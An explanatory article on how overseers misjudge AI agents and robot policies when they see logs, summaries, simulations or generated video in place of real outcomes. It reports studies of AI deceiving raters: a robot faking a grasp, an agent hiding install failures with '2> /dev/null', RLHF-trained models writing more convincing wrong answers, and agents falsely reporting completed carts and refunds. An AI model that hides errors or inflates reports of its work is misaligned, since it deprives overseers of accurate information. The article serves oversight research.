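# Judging AI behavior from previews, renderings and summaries instead of real outcomes

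## What overseers see and what actually happens

People who oversee AI systems often approve, correct or reject work without seeing its result. They watch a simulated run, a video clip or a live browser window, or read a plan, a list of steps or the system's description of what it did. Researchers in robotics, web automation and software engineering have measured how often such decisions are wrong, and in which direction.

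*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports a case from a user study in which a user asked an agent to fill a cart on a restaurant's website. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line. The agent's log listed three added items, and the user read the log and believed it, but the cart held two.

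The log is a *stand-in*, which is anything an overseer sees in place of the outcome. The *outcome* is the state of the world after the action, here a cart with two items in it. An *outcome record* is evidence of the outcome that the system being judged did not write, such as the shop's own cart page, a row in a database, a tool log or a trial on a real robot. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for people who build tests of agents, makes the same distinction using a flight booking. The agent may tell the user at the end that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

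Even when overseers record real outcomes, they need a rule for scoring them, and that rule can be bad. Anthropic describes a flight-booking test in which its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the user a better result than the test's writers had foreseen, but the test scored this as a failure.

### Before, during and after the action

Stand-ins differ in when the overseer sees them, and this affects what anyone could check.

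Before a system acts, overseers judge a forecast of the outcome. Robot developers test a *policy*, the learned rule by which a robot or agent chooses its next action, in a simulator before running it on a real robot arm. The difference between its performance in the simulator and in the real world is the *sim-to-real gap*. Some developers use a *world model*, which predicts what a camera or screen will show if the system takes a given action, often as generated video. Written plans and predicted screenshots of the next web page are also forecasts.

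While the AI is acting, the overseer may have a live view or a clip. The outcome is not yet settled, and the overseer can sometimes intervene.

After the agent acts, overseers can see records and accounts of what it did. A *trajectory* is the full sequence of an agent's observations, stated reasoning and actions on one task. Few people read a whole trajectory. Most see a *trace*, the account of the trajectory that an interface shows them, usually step descriptions, screenshots and short summaries. They may also get a test result or a *work report*, the message in which the agent tells the user what it did and what resulted. By this time the outcome exists, and somebody could in principle check it directly. Whether anyone does depends on what checking would cost, whether they have access and how patient they are.

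Magentic-UI, the interface in the cart case, offers nearly all of these in one product: a plan the user can edit, approval requests before irreversible steps, a live browser view, a trace with screenshots and a final summary.

### Four sources of error

An overseer can approve something bad for four different reasons, and each calls for a different fix.

Nishizawa, Ohkawa and colleagues (2026), in *YUBI-Real2Sim*, built a simulator for two-armed robots in which an object attaches to the gripper as soon as both fingers touch it. They chose this rule because objects in their physics engine otherwise slid slowly out of the grip. As a result, a policy with a weak grasp will not drop a cup in simulation even if it would often drop a real one, so the simulation can wrongly predict success.

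A genuine screenshot of an order confirmation page does not prove that the shop's system has recorded an order. Some web-agent tests therefore check the shop's database as well as the page.

The overseer may see a false statement. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) gives the example of an airline agent that tells a customer it has processed a $686 refund when the database has no record of one. The log in the cart case is another example.

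An overseer can misread a preview, rendering or summary even when it is accurate and contains what they need. They may skip a screenshot, or accept a wrong answer because the steps towards it look reasonable.

A clearer display helps with misreading and some omissions, but it can't correct a false log entry. To catch one, someone has to open the cart. These sources of error can also occur together. The user with the two-item cart had a false log and, in the same interface, a browser that showed the truth.

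All four can also cause the opposite mistake, where the overseer rejects something good. A simulator can be too pessimistic, and an agent can report failure on a task it completed.

### One reviewer, 1,000 results

A *false approval* is the acceptance of an action or result that was in fact wrong or harmful. A *false rejection* is the refusal of one that was in fact good. Studies count these in several ways, and the same reviewer can look excellent or poor depending on the choice. Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 results, of which 200 are wrong:

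| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result is right | 760 | 40 | 800 |
| Result is wrong | 70 | 130 | 200 |
| Total | 830 | 170 | 1,000 |

The reviewer's verdict matches the outcome in 760 + 130 = 890 cases, so the *percentage agreement* (or accuracy) is 89%. But the reviewer approves 70 of the 200 wrong results, a *false approval rate* of 35%, and rejects 40 of the 800 correct ones, a *false rejection rate* of 5%. Of the 830 results the reviewer approves, 70 (8.4%) are wrong.

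The 35% measures how well the reviewer catches errors, while the 8.4% measures how much of what the customer receives is wrong, which depends heavily on how many results were wrong before review. If the same reviewer, with the same two error rates, checked 1,000 results of which 500 were wrong, 27% of the accepted ones would be wrong and agreement would drop to 80%.

*Precision* and *recall*, the usual terms in machine learning, depend on which class a study calls "positive". If right results are the positive class, precision is the share of accepted results that are right (760 of 830, or 91.6%) and recall is the share of right results that the reviewer accepts (95%). If errors are the positive class, the same reviewer's precision is the share of rejections that were deserved (130 of 170, or 76.5%) and recall is the share of errors caught (65%). Studies of *judge models*, language models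 that decide whether another model succeeded, often treat success as the positive class. High recall in such a study means few false rejections, but it doesn't measure false approvals.

Percentage agreement has a well-known weakness. A reviewer who accepted all 1,000 results unread would agree with the outcome 80% of the time. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if each party kept its own proportion of yes and no answers but gave them at random. In the example, pₑ = 0.83 × 0.80 + 0.17 × 0.20 = 0.698, so κ = (0.89 − 0.698) / 0.302, or about 0.64, compared with zero for the reviewer who reads nothing.

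Kappa has its own weakness, because its value depends on how evenly the labels are split. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, give two tables with the same 85% agreement. Kappa is 0.70 in the table where yes and no are about equally common, but 0.32 in the one where each rater answers yes in 85 to 90% of cases. In a third table, the raters agree 90% of the time but never on a "no", and kappa is slightly below zero.

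Raw agreement can be much higher than kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) compared 21 judge models with human preferences on MT-Bench, a widely used set of paired chatbot answers, and found about 85% agreement but a kappa of about 0.48. They attribute the size of this gap to balanced labels, which seems backwards because imbalanced labels raise chance agreement in the kappa formula. Their agreement figure also excludes pairs that people called a tie, which may explain part of the gap.

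Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue that kappa is the wrong measure whenever the truth is known, because the aim is then to be right, not just to agree with another rater. They prefer balanced accuracy, which is the average of two success rates: the share of right results accepted and the share of wrong results rejected. For the reviewer above, this is (95% + 65%) / 2 = 80%. One of their examples shows why plain accuracy misleads. Among 1,000 model responses, 83 violated a policy. Judge A caught 63 of them and raised 133 false alarms, while judge B caught 47 and raised 69. B has the higher accuracy, 90% to 85%, but A has the higher balanced accuracy, 81% to 75%. A judge that never flagged anything would have a higher accuracy than either, at 92%. Whether A is the better judge depends on how much harm a missed violation does compared with a false alarm, which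 no formula can determine.

Some judges give a suspicion score instead of a yes or no. Advani, for example, derives one from judge models' stated confidence. Researchers evaluate such scores with *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the probability that a randomly chosen wrong result gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. AUROC needs no cut-off and does not change with the share of wrong results, so it doesn't show how many false alarms users will face at the cut-off they choose. If errors are rare, there can be many false alarms even when AUROC is high.

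### Getting the rate right and getting the ranking right

Developers often want to know a system's success rate, or which of two systems is better, rather than the result of a single run. Judging from previews, renderings or summaries can give a good estimate of the success rate but a bad ranking, or the reverse.

Collot and colleagues give the arithmetic. If a system's true success rate is *x*, the rate that a reviewer measures is

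*y* = (share of right results accepted) × *x* + (false approval rate) × (1 − *x*)

With the reviewer from the table, a system that truly succeeds 80% of the time scores 0.95 × 0.80 + 0.35 × 0.20 = 83%, and one that truly succeeds 60% of the time scores 71%. The two systems are still ranked correctly, but both scores are too high, the weaker system's by 11 points, and the true gap of 20 points shrinks to 12.

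The two systems stay in the right order only because the reviewer makes the same kinds of mistake with both. Suppose the weaker system writes more persuasive reports, so that the reviewer accepts 80% of its wrong results. Its measured rate becomes 0.95 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.40 = 89%, which puts it ahead of the stronger system.

Robotics researchers usually report two measures. The *Pearson correlation* measures how closely simulated and real success rates follow a straight line. *Mean maximum rank violation* (MMRV) measures ranking errors. For each policy, it takes the largest real performance difference between that policy and any other that the simulator ranks on the wrong side of it, then averages these differences over all policies. *SimFoundry* (2026), which tests robot policies in automatically built virtual scenes, says the Pearson correlation captures agreement in scores. This slightly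 overstates what it measures, because a simulator that halved every real success rate would have a perfect correlation and an MMRV of zero even though every rate it produced was wrong.

In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), people scored generated videos of eight versions of a robot policy. The scores ranked the versions correctly, but the predicted success rates were lower than the real ones. Nishizawa and colleagues found that their simulator picked the better of two policies in 8 of 9 comparisons, though its success rates differed from the real ones by 31 percentage points on average. In the ninth comparison, the policies succeeded in 8 (40%) and 7 (35%) of 20 real trials each, but scored 37.5% and 73.75% in simulation. This counts as reversing the order, but one more real success for the second policy would have made the real trial a tie.

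### When the yardstick is another judgment

In the 1,000-result example somebody knows which 200 results were wrong. Many studies have no such knowledge, for several reasons.

Sometimes an overseer's decision prevents the outcome that would show whether it was right. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) recalls working with a small-loans company whose data recorded repayment only for loans that its officers had approved, so nobody could learn whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, and it applies to any overseer who blocks an agent's action. Wrongly blocking an action mostly leaves no evidence of the mistake, although the effects of wrongly approving one eventually become visible.

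Another reason is the work that real trials take. Nishizawa and colleagues ran each policy 80 times in simulation and 20 times on a robot, where someone has to put the objects back after every trial. Some questions also can't be answered by checking a database. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) had two people label 120 customer-service episodes. They found it hard to agree on whether the agent had complied with company policy, even though both were reading the same policy document, and they had to meet, settle on a criterion and judge that question again.

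Researchers often ask people to judge recordings and treat their answers as the truth. For *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), nine graduate students labelled phone tasks from video, screenshots and the agent's own reasoning, and any two of them agreed 88.4% of the time. *AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) uses expert labels of web tasks in the same way. *CodeActionBench* (2026), a test of robot-controlling agents, instead compares agents' reports with outcomes, using an independent verifier to decide whether each attempt worked. Its three agent set-ups wrongly reported success in 15.0%, 34.2% and 26.8% of their failed attempts.

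Medical statistics, as Shankar and Bangdiwala explain, calls agreement with a gold standard *validity* and agreement with another rater, where no gold standard exists, *reliability*. Reliability can be much higher or lower than validity. Suppose a panel of experts sees the same traces as the reviewer and supplies the reference labels, and its only mistakes are to accept 50 of the 70 wrong results that the reviewer accepted. The reviewer's measured agreement rises from 89% to 94%, and the false approval rate falls from 35% to 13% (20 of the 150 results that the panel calls wrong), although the reviewer's decisions are the same. If the panel's only mistakes are instead to accept 50 wrong results that the reviewer caught, agreement is 84% and the false approval rate is 47%.

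A test's measured accuracy can be corrected for errors in the reference it is judged against, but only if we know how often the reference is wrong and whether it is wrong on the same cases as the test. In *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2021) re-analysed a cell test for precancerous changes that had been judged against an imperfect biopsy. Without correction, the test appeared to catch 65% of cases. One correction method raised that estimate to 89% and another lowered it to 50%. In their simulations, both methods failed once the errors of the test and the reference were clearly correlated.

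A judge model and a human expert should be expected to make correlated errors when they read the same trace. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* hid every automated verdict from its annotators so they could not copy them. Hiding the verdicts does not help if the trace contains a false statement that both the model and the expert rely on.

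## A robot hand that only appeared to grasp: training on what raters can see

In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot to grasp objects by showing people pairs of short clips and asking which clip was better. The robot learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp on screen. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) includes the clip and describes the fix, which was to draw thick white lines in the scene so that people could judge depth.

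The raters' approvals were the robot's training data, so each false approval made further false grasps more likely, whereas wrongly approving a refund or a shopping cart may affect only that one case. OpenAI presented the clip as an illustration and did not report how often the false grasp appeared or how many people it fooled.

### From clips to a policy

Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, describe the method, an early form of what developers now call reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and use to train chatbots. Reinforcement learning is trial-and-error training that adjusts a policy to earn a higher total reward. Usually a programmer writes the rule that gives the reward. Here a neural network, the *reward model*, learns it from people's choices. Three processes run at the same time:

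1. The policy acts in the simulator, and reinforcement learning adjusts it to raise the reward model's scores.
2. Software picks pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and a person (the *rater*) marks one as better, calls them equal or declines to compare them.
3. The software refits the reward model so that its scores explain the choices collected so far.

The third step assumes that a rater is more likely to prefer a clip the higher its total reward:

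P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

R₁ and R₂ are the sums of the reward model's scores over clips 1 and 2. If R₁ is 2 points higher than R₂, the predicted chance that the rater picks clip 1 is 88%. The software adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the raters' real choices as well as possible.

Raters took three to five seconds per comparison and made 700 comparisons for each standard robotics task and 5,500 for each Atari game. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took under an hour of a person's time, while the policy trained for about 70 simulated hours. The reward model therefore scored nearly everything the policy did, and people saw less than 1% of it.

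The camera angle matters at the second step, when the rater compares clips. The simulator stores the exact positions of the hand and the object, but the rater sees only a flat picture from one side. A real grasp and a hand hovering in front of the object can look almost the same, and a rater will prefer either to a clip where the hand is visibly in the wrong place. The rater's choices then don't train the reward model to score the two differently, so the policy can learn whichever is easier.

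Christiano and colleagues allowed for human error by assuming a 10% chance that a rater answers at random. Random errors average out as comparisons accumulate, but a camera angle that hides depth produces the same error every time, so more comparisons from that angle don't help.

Collecting feedback throughout training doesn't help much either, because it lets raters catch new behavior that looks wrong, and the false grasp looked right. It does solve a related problem. When the researchers collected all their comparisons at the start, one agent learned to play Pong without losing points but also without trying to score, which produced extremely long rallies. They concluded that people need to keep rating throughout training.

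The clips were good enough for many tasks. In the eight standard robotics tasks, the researchers could measure the true reward but never gave it to the agent. On all eight, policies trained on 700 comparisons came close to policies trained on the true reward. Human feedback did worst on the Atari game Qbert, where the agent never got past the first level. Christiano and colleagues suspect that short clips of that game are hard to judge.

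### Scoring a belief about what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, turned the grasping problem into a general theory. Let *s* be everything that happened in an episode, *G(s)* its true value to the rater, and *O(s)* what the rater saw. The rater cannot score *s* directly. They form a belief *B*, which gives a probability to each sequence of events *s′* that might lie behind what they saw, and they score the average:

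G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′)

Ordinary RLHF treats the rater's choices as if the rater had seen *s* itself. Lang and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons, the optimal policy under this method is the one with the highest average G_obs, which they call J_obs. The rater, however, wants a high average *G*, called *J*.

The rater can be wrong in two directions. The *overestimation error* E⁺ is the amount by which G_obs exceeds *G*, or zero if it doesn't. The *underestimation error* E⁻ is the amount by which *G* exceeds G_obs, or zero. Both definitions below compare a policy with π*, the policy that is truly best for the rater:

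- A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if its average E⁺ is higher than that of π* and its J_obs is also higher.
- A policy shows *overjustification* if its average E⁻ is lower than that of π* and its *J* is also lower.

In *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, Emmons, a co-author of the paper, explained deceptive inflation and overjustification to Filan using the example of a child whose parents have asked him to clean the house. Deceptive inflation is sweeping the dirt under the couch. Overjustification is carrying the broom through the living room on every trip so that his parents notice, which takes longer and gets in the way of the television. Neither definition requires intent to deceive, so a policy that happened to learn the behavior by trial and error qualifies.

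The main theorem assumes that each state always produces the same observation. Under that assumption, if training selects a policy that looks best but is not truly best, that policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

The reasoning is short. For any episode, G_obs − G = E⁺ − E⁻, so averaging over a policy's episodes gives

J_obs = J + (average E⁺) − (average E⁻)

The selected policy has a higher J_obs than π* but a lower *J*, so it must lead to more overestimation or less underestimation than π* does. More overestimation with a higher J_obs is called deceptive inflation, and less underestimation with a lower *J* is called overjustification.

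Little of this depends on reinforcement learning. Emmons thought the same trade-off arises in any process that maximizes how good things look to a person, though he wanted to check the mathematics. Filan pointed out that this would include people choosing whatever looks best to them.

### Hiding a failed installation

Lang and colleagues work through an example in which an agent installs software and the rater sees only the log. Installing a graphics driver is worth 1 point. The agent can then stop, or try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on graphics cards. This adds 10 points if it works and subtracts 5 if it fails.

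The agent can also add `2> /dev/null` to the install command, which discards error messages. A success still appears in the log, but a failure leaves no line. To the rater, a hidden failure is *r* points worse than an open one. If the log ends after the driver, the rater can't tell whether the agent stopped there or tried, failed and hid it. The rater's *suspicion* is the probability they give to a hidden failure.

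The table below applies the paper's formulas to two cases, with *r* = 1. In the first, CUDA installs successfully half the time and the rater's suspicion is 50%. In the second, it installs successfully 10% of the time and the rater's suspicion is 90%.

| Policy | Case 1: true value | Case 1: value to the rater | Case 2: true value | Case 2: value to the rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the driver | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |
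| Try CUDA, show errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA, hide errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first case, hiding errors yields 11 points when the installation works and −5 when it fails, for a true average of 3. When it fails, the rater sees a log that ends after the driver and gives equal weight to a harmless stop (1 point) and a hidden failure (−5), so they score it −2. This raises the rater's average for hiding errors to 4.5, above the 3.5 for showing them. In this example of deceptive inflation, training selects the policy that hides errors, and the rater overestimates it by 1.5 points on average.

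Hiding errors beats showing them whenever the rater's suspicion is below 5/(5 + *r*), which is 83% here. A rater who was 80% sure that a silent log meant a hidden failure would still train the agent to hide failures.

The second case shows that more suspicion can also cause problems. The installation will probably fail, so the agent should stop after the driver. But the rater distrusts the silent log that results from stopping, so training selects an open attempt that scores 3.5 points lower than stopping, an error called overjustification. When the chance of success is above zero but below one third, no level of suspicion leads ordinary RLHF to the right policy.

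Lang and colleagues also trained small policies on simulated raters' choices, varying the suspicion and the penalty. In this example, the policies switched between hiding and showing errors exactly where the formula predicted.

### What a model of the rater can repair

If developers knew what a rater would believe after seeing each log, they could look for rewards that explain the rater's choices given those beliefs. Emmons's simplest example is a screen that swaps red and blue. A developer who knows about the swap can reverse the rater's stated preference to recover the real one.

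Lang and colleagues tried this in four settings where ordinary RLHF picks the wrong policy. Two were the cases in the table, and the other two used an agent that installs Python and then NumPy, a library whose installation is silent when it succeeds. Under ordinary RLHF, the agent skipped NumPy when the rater was trusting, because the rater assumed it was there. When the rater was distrustful, the agent printed a long log that the rater didn't want to read. When training took the rater's beliefs into account, the agent used the plain, quiet installation both times.

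It also fixed the second CUDA case but not the first, where the agent kept hiding errors. A successful CUDA installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so the ratings determine only an average of the two outcomes' values. A reward function can fit every rating perfectly while giving a huge value to success with suppressed errors and a correspondingly low value to success without suppression. An agent trained on that function will hide errors. The ratings also fail to separate the two values in the second case, and Lang and colleagues attribute its correct result to luck.

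They prove that, in general, even unlimited ratings from a rater whose beliefs are fully known determine *G* only up to a constant and an *ambiguity*, ker **B** ∩ im **Γ**. The set im **Γ** contains the value functions that come from adding up rewards for individual states, and ker **B** contains the functions that average to zero under every belief the rater might form. The NumPy example has no ambiguity, which is why the repair works there. In other examples, some functions that fit all the feedback lead to policies even worse than the one ordinary RLHF would choose.

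Where there is no ambiguity, small mistakes about the rater's beliefs cause only small mistakes in the inferred values. Determining those beliefs in the first place is harder, because nobody looking at a log forms a probability for every possible state of a computer. A theoretical follow-up, *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025), replaces these probabilities with a simpler list of how strongly the rater thinks each relevant feature is present in the agent's behavior.

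The white lines in the grasping clip changed the picture rather than the reward learning, so that a hand in front of an object no longer looked like a hand around it. Emmons recommends the same approach for agents that work on a computer or the internet, with tools that let raters investigate what the agent did. These tools take time to build and use, but they can distinguish cases that no amount of modeling can.

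### Language models and hurried evaluators

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on flawed feedback makes a language model's wrong answers more convincing to real people. They used two tasks with known correct answers. In one, the model answered a two-choice question on a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word pieces) and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed all the benchmark's tests for that problem, an average of 34.

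The researchers trained Llama-2-7B to answer questions and Deepseek-Coder-7B to write programs, both small models even then. For questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and a general one trained on votes from a public chatbot comparison site. For programs, they had noticed in a pilot study that people mostly checked code with a couple of simple tests, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests.

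They then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python. The readers had three minutes per question and could see the passage, while the students had ten minutes and could write and run their own tests. Both groups judged outputs for 250 questions per task, without knowing which outputs came from before training and which from after, and earned more for correct verdicts.

| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programs |
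|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False approval rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

True accuracy barely changed in any of the three set-ups. The false approval rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise in those rates can't be due to harder questions. With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance.

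Carelessness doesn't explain it either. Readers used their full three minutes both before and after the model was trained, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. After training, the question-answering model's invented evidence was more convincing and its arguments were more consistent. The trained model's programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied on their own tests. Wrong programs often passed all of these tests, whereas wrong programs from before training typically failed the first. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's. The earlier model's program failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58.3% of the benchmark's.

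### A missing story and a newer model

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, an ICLR 2026 blog post, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the experiment's code and found that the reward models for the question task scored arguments about a story without receiving its text. The model in training received only the opening of each story, roughly the first 480 tokens. GPT-4o classified 86 to 88% of these openings as not containing enough information to answer the question. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

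Under these conditions the model could rarely work out the right answer, and the reward model couldn't have recognized it, so training could only reward persuasive arguments. The programming task had a milder version of this problem because the code cut off about a third of the task descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens.

Chandna and colleagues then reran the question task with the general reward. They gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama-3.1-8B, asked for reasoning before the answer, and instructed the judge to treat any quotation not found word for word in the story as unreliable. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% over training, compared with about 50% throughout the original experiment. When they restored the truncation but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

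Wen's team replied in the forum version of the post, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, that they had withheld the passage on purpose to imitate a person with no time to check a long document. They also said that truncation is common outside the largest laboratories. One commenter objected that the original paper had presented its set-up as standard practice. The commenter has a point, because the paper described "a standard RLHF pipeline" and did not mention the missing passage.

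The rerun covered only one of the three set-ups and used no human evaluators, so the false approval rates in the table still measure how people judged those outputs. The code review changes the explanation for those rates. The experiment is good evidence that training against a judge who can't see the relevant facts, the situation in Lang and colleagues' theory, produces convincing errors, but it is poor evidence about RLHF in which the judge can see them.

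In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied a shopping assistant, based on Llama-3-8B, that advised customers who could see a product's price but not its features. The researchers controlled what the assistant knew about the feature the customer wanted, and a second language model classified the assistant's claims. After training for immediate user satisfaction, the assistant said that the product had the feature in 84.5% of cases where it had no information, up from 20.9% before training. Where its information showed that the product lacked the feature, the rate rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. From separate multiple-choice questions, the researchers concluded that the model had become less committed to reporting the facts, but not much more confused about them.

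The two newer results are consistent with each other. In Chandna and colleagues' version of the reading task, a better model could earn more reward by finding the right answer, and it did. A better shopping assistant can't give a cheap phone a feature it lacks, and the honest answer disappoints the customer. Greater capability should therefore help when the task is within reach and raters approve of the truth, but there is less reason to expect it to help when the truth displeases them. *RLHS* (2025) tries another remedy, collecting feedback after simulating the consequences.

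All these training experiments used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, far smaller and weaker than today's leading systems. None of them measures how often the leading systems mislead their raters.

### Favored by training, but how often?

The theorem doesn't supply that number either, because it gives the direction of the error but not its size. A policy that fools the rater by a hundredth of a point satisfies the definition as well as one that fools them by a hundred points. The theorem also describes the policy that training would reach with unlimited comparisons and perfect optimization. Real training stops earlier and may never produce the trick. Raters can also discover the trick and change what they look at, as the OpenAI researchers did when they added the lines.

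A limited view matters more when good and bad results often look alike, and when the misleading behavior is easier to learn than the real one. For most of the 2017 robotics tasks, the clips showed what mattered, and training on them worked nearly as well as training on the true reward.

Some of the theory's simplifications make it too optimistic. Lang and colleagues assume that raters weigh the possibilities sensibly, and they expect real raters to do no better. They also assume that what the rater sees depends only on the state of the world. This leaves out agents that tell the rater what they achieved, such as their hypothetical AI asset manager that reports gains while the money is disappearing. A system that reports on its own results has more ways to inflate them than a robot that can only choose where to put its hand.

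Some evidence comes from systems in use. Chandna and colleagues accept that production models have learned to mislead people, but they attribute this to training on users' reactions rather than on paid annotators' judgments. Coding agents also sometimes report work as done when it isn't. An outsider who doesn't know what an agent's raters saw during training can't tell whether those reports were caused by training on a limited view or were simply mistakes.

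## Robots judged in simulators and generated video

The outcome of a robot policy is what happens to real objects, and measuring it takes a lot of work. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that evaluating one policy, OpenVLA, took 100 hours of human work for 2,500 trials. Someone has to watch every trial, and the objects never start in exactly the same places. Some tests, such as checking whether a robot would put plastic on a hot stove, could also damage the robot or hurt someone. Robot developers therefore do much of their testing in simulation, as do developers of driverless cars and software agents.

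### Rebuilt scenes and predicted video

A physics simulator tracks the shape and position of every object and calculates what happens when they touch. In 2024 Xuanlin Li and colleagues introduced SIMPLER, the first demonstration that simulation can help evaluate policies built for real robot arms. They pasted backgrounds from real photographs behind the simulated robot. Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *PolaRiS* that this doesn't work with a moving camera, such as the wrist-mounted camera that most newer policies rely on. SIMPLER's scores also don't correlate strongly with how newer policies perform on real robots.

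PolaRiS rebuilds the whole scene in three dimensions:

1. A person films the empty scene for two to five minutes, and films the robot separately.
2. Software converts the films into small, flat, colored discs, a technique called Gaussian splatting. A computer can then draw the scene from any angle, including the wrist camera's.
3. Software extracts solid surfaces from the discs, and a physics engine uses these to calculate contacts.
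4. A generative model builds each movable object from one or more photographs.
5. The person arranges the objects and writes a rule for success, such as the tape being in the container.

This takes less than 20 minutes of a person's time and usually less than an hour in total.

A world model has learned from robot recordings how the picture changes when the robot moves, so researchers don't need to rebuild the scene. In a *closed-loop* test, the policy receives a real photograph and chooses a movement, the world model generates the next frames, and the policy chooses its next movement based on those frames. In a *replay*, researchers instead give the world model the movements that a robot made in an earlier real trial. This tests whether the model predicts the consequences of known movements, but the policy never has to react to generated images.

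A physics simulator can check for success using the objects' stored positions. A world model produces only video, so a person or a judge model has to watch it and decide whether the robot succeeded. The judge may misread the video, and the video itself may be wrong. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video*, distinguish between frames that follow smoothly from one another and frames that show a consistent world. For example, a generated video can show a mug rising smoothly with a gripper that never closed on it.

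### A perfect correlation with every rate wrong

Researchers usually measure agreement between simulation and reality with the Pearson correlation and MMRV. Suppose they test *N* policies, and policy *i* has a real success rate Rᵢ and a simulated success rate Sᵢ. With R̄ and S̄ as the averages over all policies, the correlation is

r = Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)(Sᵢ − S̄) / √(Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)² × Σ(Sᵢ − S̄)²)

The mean maximum rank violation is

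MMRV = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ ( |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| × v(i, j) )

Here v(i, j) is 1 if the simulator puts policies *i* and *j* in the wrong order, and 0 otherwise. The table shows both measures for three policies in two imaginary simulators.

| | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Correlation | MMRV | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real robot | 20% | 40% | 60% | | | |
| Simulator A | 60% | 80% | 100% | 1.00 | 0 | 40 points |
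| Simulator B | 35% | 30% | 60% | 0.78 | 0.13 | 8 points |

Simulator A overstates every success rate by 40 points, but its rates correlate perfectly with the real ones and it ranks the policies correctly. Simulator B's rates are much closer to the real ones, but it puts policies 1 and 2 in the wrong order. The real rates of those two policies differ by 20 points, so each contributes 0.20 to simulator B's MMRV. Policy 3 contributes nothing, which makes the average 0.13.

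A developer can use simulator A to pick the best of the three policies. But it would mislead a customer deciding whether policy 3 is reliable enough to buy, because policy 3 never fails in the simulator but fails four times in ten in reality.

MMRV also depends on how much the policies' real success rates differ. Ranking two policies in the wrong order barely raises it if their rates are one point apart. That is reasonable, because choosing the slightly worse policy does little harm, but it makes a low MMRV easy to achieve when all the policies are about equally good.

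### A benchmark that most policies pass

Jain and colleagues tested PolaRiS with four widely used types of policy and six tasks, such as stacking blocks and moving a sponge into a frying pan. For each task, they ran each policy 20 times on a real arm and 50 times in the simulator, giving partial credit for steps such as reaching and lifting. The correlation between real and simulated scores averaged 0.9 over the six tasks and was 0.81 on the task where it was lowest, although each figure comes from only a handful of policies.

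They also tried Libero, a popular benchmark with hand-built simulated scenes. They trained every policy on its 90 tasks and gave each one 4,500 test trials. Nearly all the policies scored between 90% and 95%, but on real robots the same policies ranged from weak to strong. The Libero scores were too close to the top of the scale to separate the policies. More trials would have made the scores more precise, but no better at predicting real performance.

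Realistic images were not enough either, because before any extra training, PolaRiS scores correlated too weakly with real ones to rank the policies accurately. To find the cause, Jain and colleagues combined parts of the simulator with parts of the real world. Performance dropped by about 25% across three tasks when a policy saw simulated images while a real arm carried out the movements, but it didn't fall when the policy saw real camera images and the simulator determined the arm's movements. The researchers blame small visual differences that a person would hardly notice, such as slightly wrong lighting and missing shadows between objects. Someone judging the simulator by eye could think it good enough when it isn't.

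Before scoring, PolaRiS trains each policy for another 1,000 steps on a mixture of 90% real and 10% simulated demonstrations, using simulated scenes that are not part of the test. The extra training takes under 25 minutes and made the rankings much better, but it means PolaRiS scores a retrained version of the policy. Too much retraining weakened the correlation again.

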